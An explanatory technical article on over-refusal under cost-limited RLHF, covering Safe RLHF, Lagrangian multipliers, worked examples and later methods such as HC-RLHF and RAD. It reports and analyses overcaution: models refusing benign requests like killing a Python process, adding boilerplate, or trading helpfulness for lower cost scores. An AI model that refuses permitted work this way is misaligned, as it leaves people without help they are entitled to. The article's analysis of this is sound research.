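# Over-refusal and the helpfulness–harmlessness frontier under tight cost limits

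## How a harm limit enters language model training

Over-refusal occurs when a language model declines a request it could have answered safely. It appears mostly in models trained to avoid harm, because a refusal rarely gives the user anything dangerous. One training method makes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness explicit. Developers train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm, called the cost, under a limit they set in advance. Researchers disagree about whether such a limit improves the trade-off compared with older methods or only strikes a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

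### Helpfulness and harm as separate scores

A pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually turn it into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this process in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

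The reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores how helpful response y is to prompt x. It learns from people's comparisons of two responses, typically using the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score difference of 2 in favor of y₁ gives about 88%.

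Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model that trains hard against it drifts towards text that scores well and helps nobody. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The model then maximises

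E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In this form the penalty is heaviest when the new model puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever have written.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to capture in the same score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer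 ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

The cost model, a function c(x, y) that scores how harmful a response is, is trained on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings alone cannot support a limit because they fix only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to child abuse. An extra term in the cost model's training loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which makes zero the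 boundary between safe and unsafe.

### The cost limit

Ideally every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues started from that requirement and dropped it, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response. They limited the average instead. With the KL penalty written out, the problem becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

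The cost limit τ is the highest average cost the trained model may have, so a lower τ is stricter. Because the limit applies to the average, a model can satisfy τ = 0 while some of its answers are harmful, if its other answers have costs far enough below zero.

Papers write the limit in different ways, and in some of them a larger number means a stricter limit. Dai and colleagues require E[c] + d ≤ 0, so τ = −d and a larger d is stricter. In their three rounds of training, τ was 0, then −3, then −3 again. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) score safety, which is cost with the sign flipped. They require the trained model's average safety to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin b, so τ equals the reference model's average cost minus b, and a larger b is again stricter. If the reference model's average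 cost is 1, a margin of 4 is equivalent to τ = −3. The margin form still works when the cost model's zero is in the wrong place, because shifting every cost by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the two models.

The older alternative, fixed-weight training, sets no limit on cost. Some papers call it reward shaping. The developer chooses a weight λ, trains the model on r − λc from start to finish, and measures the average cost afterwards. A larger λ penalizes harm more, but reward and cost have no common unit, so the developer can't tell in advance from the value of λ how harmful the resulting model will be. A cost limit is at least expressed in units of cost.

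### One round of adaptive-multiplier training

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues borrowed a standard device from constrained optimisation, the Lagrangian. It moves the constraint into the objective with a weight, the multiplier λ:

E[r] − λ(E[c] − τ).

For any given λ, the term λτ is constant, so the language model is trained to maximise r − λc. This is the same score as in fixed-weight training, except that λ now changes during training.

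A round begins with a batch of prompts. The language model writes responses to them, the reward model and the cost model score each response, and the optimiser updates the language model on r − λc, less the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how far a single update can carry the model. Then λ moves by the gap between average cost and the limit:

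ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − τ).

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average over recent responses, which reduces the noise from any single batch. Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ above zero. Dai and colleagues started their third round with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and τ = −3. With these settings, if recent responses average a cost of −1, the model is 2 over the limit, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08. If they average −4, the model is 1 under the limit and λ falls to about 0.96. Each step is small, but the steps accumulate for as long as the gap keeps its sign, so λ grows without end if no reachable model can satisfy the limit. Huang and colleagues rule out that case by assuming that there is some model whose average cost is strictly below the limit.

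The same λ and β can lead to quite different training in different papers, depending on how the terms are scaled. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a share 1/(1 + λ) of the weight and cost has the rest. The shares are equal at λ = 1, and cost has nine tenths of the weight at λ = 9. They also subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add half to the cost, so after the division the penalty has a constant strength of β/2 for any λ. Huang and colleagues do not divide the score, so a large λ lets the cost term outweigh the KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model.

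### Refusal, over-refusal, evasion and the frontier

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, such as a model saying it will not explain how to kill a person. Over-refusal is declining a request that the model could answer safely. The standard example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Anthropic similarly uses the term for refusals of benign prompts. An evasive answer leaves out the help without openly refusing. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example from a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 model, which answered the Python question by saying that killing the process is generally not recommended and that the user might restart the process or the computer. A version with different training named the command that stops the process.

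Studies draw the line between refusing and evading differently. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) counted a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, and a reply that declines and then answers anyway as a partial one. A provider's own filter can also stop a request, in which case the user may get no text from the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) treats such blocks as distinct from refusals in the model's voice. A cost limit in training cannot explain these blocks, because it affects only what the model writes.

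The frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where a model can become more helpful only by becoming more harmful. If two models give harmful answers equally often, the less helpful one is not on the frontier. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) plots helpfulness against harmlessness for its training runs, and the points trace a rough frontier for each type of model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals, which means a gain on at least one without a loss on the other. Tightening a harm limit alone only moves a model along the existing frontier, so the model becomes less harmful but also less helpful.

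### Over-refusal since 2022

This problem has existed since the method was first used. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that many of their early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Users who expressed any displeasure might be told to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They attributed part of the problem to their data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but little about how to respond well to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Later in 2022, the *Constitutional AI* experiments, which replaced human harmlessness judgements with a model's, had a related problem. Over-trained models became harsh or attached boilerplate to most of their replies to hostile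 prompts.

In 2023, chat models were publicly mocked for refusing harmless requests. Asked how to kill a Linux process, Meta's Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being", in an exchange that Lambert reproduces. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar answer about Python processes. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Some of these refusals came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model, rather than from training. When the researchers removed it, full refusals fell to 14%. Lambert likewise blames deployment settings and the developers' data guidelines more than RLHF itself. Still, 14% is a high refusal rate for safe questions, and the system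 prompt cannot explain it.

Three years later, crude over-refusal has largely disappeared from the leading commercial models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six production models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites. The classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, with few refusals left to detect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The old behaviour is easy to bring back, though. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model trained on bare refusals as its safety examples still would not explain how to kill a Python process.

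The remaining over-refusal is concentrated in particular subjects. On Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, according to the system card as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. On the public leaderboard of *RefusalBench*, a set of biological research prompts, the same model refused 33% of the benign ones, while xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. The later Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign trials in *RefusalBench* (2026), though the trials covered only twelve prompts, each attempted five times. Separate classifiers flag requests to Claude Fable 5 about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic concedes, as *Behold Mythos!* reports, that they can interfere with legitimate work. The trade-off also remains where refusals are rare. Claude Mythos 5.1 seldom over-refused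 on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Three views of the cost limit

Dai and colleagues hold that a multiplier which adapts during training reaches better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than any fixed weight they tried. The mathematics of Huang and colleagues instead supports the view that a cost limit only selects a value of λ, and that training with that value fixed from the start would produce the same model. A third view is that the choice of optimiser is secondary, because the cost model determines whether a careful, useful answer can score as well as a blank refusal.

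## Why tight limits and large multipliers favour refusal

The three views of the cost limit differ on how good a trade-off training can reach, but the same explanation of why pressure on cost leads to refusals applies under all three. A refusal contains almost nothing harmful or helpful, so a cost model tends to give it a low score whatever the user asked, and its reward is low too. When λ is small, the missing reward outweighs the saving in cost, so the optimiser makes answers more likely. A large λ reverses this balance and makes refusals more likely.

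### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, half of the prompts a model receives are borderline but legitimate, such as a question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The model can answer these directly, answer carefully by focusing on which products to keep apart, or refuse. The other half are ordinary, such as a request for a soup recipe, and the model can only answer or refuse. The table gives invented scores for each response.

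| Prompt | Response | Reward r | Cost c | Training score r − λc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Direct answer | 3 | +1 | 3 − λ |
| Borderline | Careful answer | 2 | −1 | 2 + λ |
| Borderline | Refusal | 0 | −3 | 3λ |
| Ordinary | Answer | 3 | −4 | 3 + 4λ |
| Ordinary | Refusal | 0 | −5 | 5λ |

Only the direct answer counts as harmful, because only its cost is above zero. Leaving the KL penalty aside, training pushes the model towards the response with the highest training score for each prompt. On the borderline prompt, the direct answer scores highest until λ = 0.5, where it ties with the careful answer at 2.5. The careful answer then scores highest until λ = 1, where it ties with the refusal at 3. The refusal scores highest when λ is above 1. On the ordinary prompt, the answer scores higher until λ = 3, where both responses score 15.

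| λ | Borderline prompt | Ordinary prompt | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Direct answer | Answer | −1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Careful answer | Answer | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 to 3 | Refusal | Answer | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| Above 3 | Refusal | Refusal | −4 | 0 |

The same table shows what each cost limit requires. Any limit from 0 down to −1.5 leaves the direct answer in place, because the low costs of the ordinary answers offset the harmful ones. At τ = −2.5 the model has to give the careful answer every time, at τ = −3.5 it has to refuse every borderline prompt, and at τ = −4 it has to refuse everything. Limits between these values require mixtures. At τ = −3, for example, the best model answers half of the borderline prompts carefully and refuses the other half, for an average reward of 2. No model can go below −4, so under a limit of −5 an adaptive multiplier would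 grow without bound.

Each further reduction in cost loses more reward per unit than the last. Moving from direct to careful answers lowers the average cost by 1 and the average reward by 0.5. Refusing the borderline prompts lowers both by another 1. Refusing the ordinary prompts lowers the cost by only 0.5 but the reward by 1.5, a loss of 3 per unit of cost. The model's behaviour changes when λ passes each of these rates (0.5, 1 and 3), because training favours any change that loses less than λ in reward per unit of cost removed.

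### Why safe answers can still lose

Refusing to give the soup recipe makes nobody safer, because the answer already has a cost of −4, well below the safety threshold of zero. But refusing lowers the cost to −5, which reduces the average as much as lowering another response from +1 to 0. A model under a tight limit can therefore meet part of it by refusing harmless requests. Cost models are likely to give safe responses different costs, because some of the ranked pairs they learn from contain two safe responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that they can even score a response as harmful when people labelled it safe.

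Clipping the cost at zero would remove this incentive in the example. If training used max(c, 0) instead of c, the careful answer, the ordinary answer and both refusals would all have a cost of zero. On the borderline prompt, the scores would be 3 − λ for the direct answer, 2 for the careful one and 0 for the refusal. The careful answer would score highest for every λ above 1, and no λ would make a refusal the best response to either prompt.

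Research on language models offers some evidence for this, although the cost is length, not harm. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model to solve problems within an average budget of B tokens (word fragments). An answer of length L had cost (L − B)/B, which is negative for any answer under the budget. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, this cost drove the model to extremely short, degenerate outputs early in training, and its reward dropped sharply. When the researchers clipped the cost at zero, training stayed stable. They still used the unclipped average to update λ, which lets λ fall when the model is under budget.

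A very short output, like a refusal, has a low cost on any prompt. But the collapse did not last. At the end of training, the model with the unclipped cost solved 47.37% of test problems using 3,281 tokens on average, while the model with the clipped cost solved 48.33% using 2,119 tokens. So the experiment is better evidence that an unclipped cost makes training unstable than that it leaves a model permanently unhelpful.

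Liu and colleagues also put a ceiling on λ. In their setup, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens has a cost of about 1.67, so without the ceiling, any λ above 0.6 would rank it below a wrong answer that stays within the budget. In the worked example, a ceiling just under 1 would likewise protect the careful answer, but the model could then fail to meet any limit below −2.5.

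### The effect in language models

In practice a KL penalty makes these switches gradual. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the model that maximises the training score for a fixed λ:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β).

Each response's probability starts at its value under the reference model and rises or falls according to its score. Suppose the reference model refuses 1% of ordinary prompts. With β = 0.1, refusals in the example reach half of the replies to ordinary prompts at λ ≈ 3.5 instead of 3, and with β = 1 they reach half at λ ≈ 7.6. A stronger KL penalty therefore delays refusal but does not rule it out. Under the same rule, average cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance in cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. The fall slows only once nearly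 all the likely responses to each prompt have similar costs, as they also do in a model that always refuses.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the score without training a model. For each prompt, they drew several responses from a frozen model and kept the one with the highest r − λc. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, they calculated that λ = 0.6 would just meet their limit. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. At λ = 2.0, separate reward and cost models scored the selected responses as less helpful and only marginally less harmful. Because λ stayed fixed and the model never changed, the loss of helpfulness must come from the score itself rather than from a problem in training.

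GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, gave similar ratings at λ = 0 and λ = 2.0. The researchers attributed this to the judge mostly grading overall quality, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. They did not count refusals, so the lost helpfulness could equally have come from vaguer answers.

The effect also appears when training enforces a limit. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model under several cost limits. Looser limits raised reward and lowered harmlessness, as expected from the worked example.

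### How the multiplier overshoots

Fixed-weight training with a large λ, which Dai and colleagues also tried, applies the same heavy pressure from the first step to the last. An adaptive multiplier can reach a large λ by accident. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described the problem in simulated robots before anyone applied cost limits to chat models. They used the simple update

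λ_new = max(0, λ + α · (average cost − τ)).

Engineers call this integral control because λ is a running total of past violations. It peaks when the average cost comes down to the limit, even though the model no longer needs extra pressure at that point, and it falls only after the cost drops below the limit.

In the worked example, suppose the limit is −2.5, the step size α is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. If the model keeps giving direct answers for ten updates, its average cost is 1 over the limit each time, so λ rises to 1.5. The model then switches to careful answers, which meet the limit exactly, so λ stays at 1.5. At that value, however, the careful answer scores 3.5 and the refusal 4.5, so training pushes the model towards refusals. The average cost drops to −3.5, 1 under the limit, and λ takes five updates to fall back to 1. The careful answer scores best again only when λ is below 1.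 Dai and colleagues' update accumulates violations in the same way, and their moving average adds some delay.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, costs swung above and below the limit in most of the environments they tried. Faster updates to λ removed the swings but reduced the reward, because the weight on cost jumped between extremes and the robots had less chance to learn the task. To fix this, the researchers added one term that is proportional to the current violation, and so shrinks as soon as the violation does, and another that responds to rising costs. With the proportional term, they got high rewards and fewer violations over a wide range of update speeds.

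An overshoot could do more lasting damage in a language model, which learns only from its own responses. If λ stays high until careful answers have almost vanished from those responses, the optimiser will have few of them to reinforce when λ later falls. The KL penalty works against this if the reference model rarely refused.

Direct evidence for this effect in language models is mild. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, the multiplier λ rose while the cost was over the limit and fell once the cost was below it. Ceilings of 5, 10 and 20 on λ gave identical final scores, which suggests that λ never reached 5. Liu and colleagues varied the speed of their multiplier updates tenfold, with a lower ceiling on λ for the fastest updates, and all the models ended with comparable rewards.

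### A limit of zero in robotics

Training can go badly under a very strict cost limit. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had simulated robots push a box to a goal without hitting obstacles. The cost of an episode was the number of time steps when the robot violated a safety constraint. They cut the limit to 0, from the 25 used in earlier work on these tasks. Two standard methods with adaptive multipliers, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, then earned little reward. On each of six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded at most 3% of the time and TRPO-Lagrangian at most 11%.

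On one task with a four-legged robot, both methods had zero cost and zero successes, the closest robotic equivalent of refusing every request. In a trial with a real robot arm, the arm trained with TRPO-Lagrangian also incurred no cost in ten attempts, but it only moved towards the box and never got it to the goal.

Most of the simulated failures were worse than excessive caution, though. On the harder of two tasks with a car-like robot, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded 1% of the time and still had an average cost of 54. Yang and colleagues blame unstable training. Their method, which plans a safe path separately so that the robot only has to learn the task, succeeded 55% to 88% of the time with an average cost below 0.5. Good behaviour was therefore possible almost at the limit, but the multiplier methods did not find it. A language model could fail in the same way if it never learned the careful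 answer, so a refusal after strict training does not prove that the limit ruled out a better answer.

### A margin for error: HC-RLHF

Some researchers make the limit stricter on purpose, to be confident that the finished model really meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, call their method HC-RLHF. During training it requires

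mean cost + K(δ) · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

δ is the accepted chance of ending up with a model whose true average cost is over the limit, and they set it to 0.1. K(δ) is larger when δ is smaller or when there are fewer samples. Their formula gives a K of about 0.5 for a batch of 128 responses and a test set of 4,000 prompts. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, the mean has to be about 2 below τ. After training, the method runs a separate test on the 4,000 prompts to estimate an upper bound on the average cost, and returns no model if the bound is over the limit. A model that refused everything would easily pass this test.

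The worked example suggests such a margin should increase refusals. Under a limit of −2.5, careful answers just pass the ordinary rule. They cost −1 on borderline prompts and −4 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With K = 0.5, they score −1.75 under the cautious rule and fail. Refusing every borderline prompt scores −3.25 under the same rule and passes. A model that mixes careful answers and refusals would have to refuse more than half of the borderline prompts to pass.

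The experiments did not show the loss of helpfulness that this implies. The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, on three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT judge preferred HC-RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen2-1.5B followed a similar trend to the two larger models in the table.

| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
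|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The trained reward model's scores were consistent with this. When the cost model rated both methods' responses safe, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward 70.21% of the time with LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% with Qwen2.5-3B.

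The arithmetic describes the best model available under each limit, and a trained model can fall well short of that, so these results do not contradict it. In the example, a model that answers borderline prompts carefully but refuses the soup recipe has an average cost of −3 and an average reward of 1. Refusing the borderline prompts and answering the ordinary ones would improve both numbers, to −3.5 and 1.5. If HC-RLHF really did gain on both measures, the Safe RLHF models were not on the frontier, and the comparison cannot show how much reward a model on the frontier would lose under a stricter limit.

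The size of the gain may also be overstated. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, whose two ratings were closely correlated in the later selection experiment. Its harmlessness instructions called for safe responses to provide more helpful information, so a more helpful answer could win on both counts. Both methods had trained against the reward model, so it is not an independent check either. HC-RLHF also used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than the PPO used by Dai and colleagues, so the optimiser may account for part of the difference.

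The rule may also help a little. It penalises spread in both directions, so a response whose cost is far below average increases the standard deviation. Under the researchers' formula, lowering a response's cost stops improving the training score once the cost is 1/K standard deviations below the mean, or 2 when K is 0.5. Under the ordinary rule, lowering the cost keeps improving the score however low it gets.

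Chittepu and colleagues also varied the limit, setting τ to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, but only for LLaMA3.2-3B and with one training run per setting. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Over-refusal should be most visible in these settings, but the researchers report only whether each model met its limit, not how helpful it was. These limits also cannot be compared with Dai and colleagues' limits, because HC-RLHF's cost model learned from rankings alone.

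### Limiting the whole range of costs

To stop a good average from hiding very harmful responses, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of the trained model's costs with the reference model's. Their method is called RAD, for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed, so that only a tenth of responses cost more than Q(0.9). The trained model is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its Q(q) is no higher than the reference model's for any q. Training aims at a looser condition:

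∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_trained(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the range where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model's responses have costs of −2, 0 and 2. A trained model with costs of −12, −10 and −8 improves by 10 at each point and satisfies κ = 10. A model with costs of −30, −2 and 2 also satisfies it, with improvements of 28, 2 and 0, although its worst response is no safer than the reference model's. So this condition, like a limit on the average, can reward a model for making safe responses even safer.

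Weighting parts of the range differently can change that. The researchers trained seven versions of RAD, one with equal weights and six without. One of the six, CVaR, counts only the most harmful tenth of responses. In principle this should spare ordinary prompts from refusal, since lowering the cost of a soup recipe doesn't affect the worst tenth.

All versions started from Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so the researchers gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 for a fair comparison. That limit is very strict because, on the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 10 between two responses means the cost model assigns a probability of more than 99.99% that people would call the higher-cost one more harmful.

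The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 55% for the reference model. Five versions of RAD scored higher, at 94% to 97%. The equal-weight version scored 92%, and a version aimed at the 90th percentile of cost scored 88%, with large differences between training runs. Four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF according to the reward model. The other three were less helpful, including CVaR, which had the highest share of safe responses.

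The CVaR result fits the general idea that more safety reduces helpfulness somewhat, but average cost cannot explain it. CVaR's average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and only its most harmful responses had lower costs. The model lost helpfulness even though it was under less pressure to lower its average cost. It is unknown which prompts accounted for the loss, because refusals on harmless prompts were not counted in either the RAD or the HC-RLHF experiments.

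Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on prompts from outside its training data, using HarmBench, a set of requests designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The version that gives exponentially more weight to high-cost responses beat Safe RLHF on 28.0% of prompts, lost on 19.9% and tied on the rest, while the equal-weight version won on 38.0% and lost on 39.8%. Because every HarmBench prompt asks for something harmful, a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, could do very well on this test.

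## The case that an adaptive multiplier beats a fixed weight

Supporters of adaptive multipliers expect them to produce a more helpful model at the same level of safety, because the penalty for harm eases once the average cost is under the limit, while a fixed weight stays the same throughout training. The main evidence for this is still the original Safe RLHF experiment, in which Dai and colleagues compared the two methods.

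### The Safe RLHF experiment

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. About half of its responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful. Dai and colleagues trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they generated new responses, collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, fitted a new reward model and cost model, and fine-tuned the language model with an adaptive multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model with hostile prompts and added the successful attacks to the training set. The reference model also changed each round, so the KL penalty kept Beaver-v3 close to Beaver-v2 rather than to Alpaca-7B.

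The safe/unsafe labels set the zero point that the cost limit relies on. The first round's cost model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero. The next two models did so for about 85%, on data that included the new attacks.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also compared the models in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores. Human judges put Beaver-v3 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 245 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

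The model became both safer and more helpful, so a cost limit does not have to make a model less helpful than it was before training. But these gains come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of fresh data and hostile prompts. The researchers did not run three rounds with a fixed weight, so the fall to 2.45% does not show how much the adaptive multiplier contributed.

### Seven fixed weights and one adaptive run

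Dai and colleagues trained models on r − λc with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and compared them with a model trained by Safe RLHF, which adapts λ during training. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model to Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the researchers still found the improvements inferior to those from Safe RLHF.

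They attribute the difference to timing. Their plot of λ and the moving average of cost in the first round shows that λ is smaller when the model satisfies the limit, so training then puts less weight on reducing cost further. The third round fits this account, since Beaver-v2 was already fairly safe and further training mainly raised the reward while keeping most responses harmless.

This explanation is incomplete, because a smaller fixed weight would also have avoided excessive pressure. Adaptation can beat every fixed weight only if the order of the pressure matters, so that strong pressure early and weak pressure later produce a model that no constant pressure would. This is plausible for a language model that learns from its own responses, because its early training affects which responses it produces later. But the claim that order matters conflicts with Huang and colleagues' mathematics,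 in which the best model for a given λ does not depend on how λ reached that value.

The experiment is weak evidence that an adaptive multiplier beats a fixed weight. It compares one adaptive run with a curve of fixed weights, so it cannot show whether adaptation would also win under a stricter or looser limit. Dai and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. The λ plot comes from the first round, when τ was 0, which suggests that the comparison used that limit too. However, Dai and colleagues did not choose any of the fixed weights to reach the same average cost.

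The weights are also far apart. In the worked example of borderline and ordinary prompts, the careful answer is the single best choice when λ is between 0.5 and 1, but none of the seven weights is in that range. If a developer tried only weights of 0.01 and 2, the first would give an average cost of −1.5 and a reward of 3, and the second a cost of −3.5 and a reward of 1.5. On a straight line between those two results, the reward is 2.25 at a cost of −2.5. An adaptive run with τ = −2.5 could reach a reward of 2.5 and appear to beat fixed weights, although a fixed weight of 0.7 would do just as well.

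The KL penalty may also have differed between the adaptive and fixed-weight runs. In the adaptive run, dividing the score by 1 + λ has the same effect as training on r − λc with a KL penalty of 0.05 × (1 + λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 1 and about 5 at λ = 100. Dai and colleagues do not state that the fixed-weight runs used this scaling. If those runs had an ordinary penalty of 0.1, the penalty keeping the model close to Alpaca-7B at a weight of 100 was about 50 times weaker than it would be in an adaptive run at the same λ. This could explain some of the poor results at high weights, but it matters little at weights of 1 and 2, which compete best with the adaptive run. The researchers do not report how far any model moved from Alpaca-7B.

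The evaluation also did not measure refusals on harmless prompts. It used prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets and a sample of the hostile prompts. A low helpfulness score at a weight of 100 could therefore reflect blanket refusal, vague answers or damaged text. The scores are even harder to interpret because GPT-4 was instructed to favour harmless responses that also followed the user's instructions, so a blunt refusal could lose on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

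### Later comparisons in language models

The closest replication is from a team that shares several members with the first. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that take images as well as text. On Qwen2-VL-7B, they tested several values of λ, each both as a fixed weight and as the starting point for an adaptive multiplier. With fixed weights, the results varied sharply with λ, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. The adaptive runs won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the initial λ.

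This is good evidence that adaptation protects against a badly chosen weight. It is weaker evidence that adaptation improves the best achievable trade-off, since Ji and colleagues allow that a carefully chosen fixed weight might do well on both measures. Their adaptive method also required choosing a ceiling on λ, because plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse.

The path of λ in their training supports the idea that order matters. It rose quickly to the ceiling, stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer, then oscillated and finally declined to zero. At λ = 0 the model trains only for helpfulness, so its safety at that point must come from earlier training. The team also trained a version of Qwen2-VL-7B for helpfulness alone, which amounts to a fixed weight of zero. On the VLSBench test set, that model and the Safe RLHF-V model had similar win rates for helpfulness,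 85.9% and 85.0%, but their win rates for safety were 43.7% and 60.5%. Two runs that end at λ = 0 can therefore produce different models. A small positive fixed weight might still have matched the adaptive run.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* trains models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with fixed weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and reports that an adaptive version did better. However, the adaptive version started from the finished weight-2 model and received up to an hour of additional training, which could explain the gain on its own. A fair test would give the fixed-weight model the same extra training.

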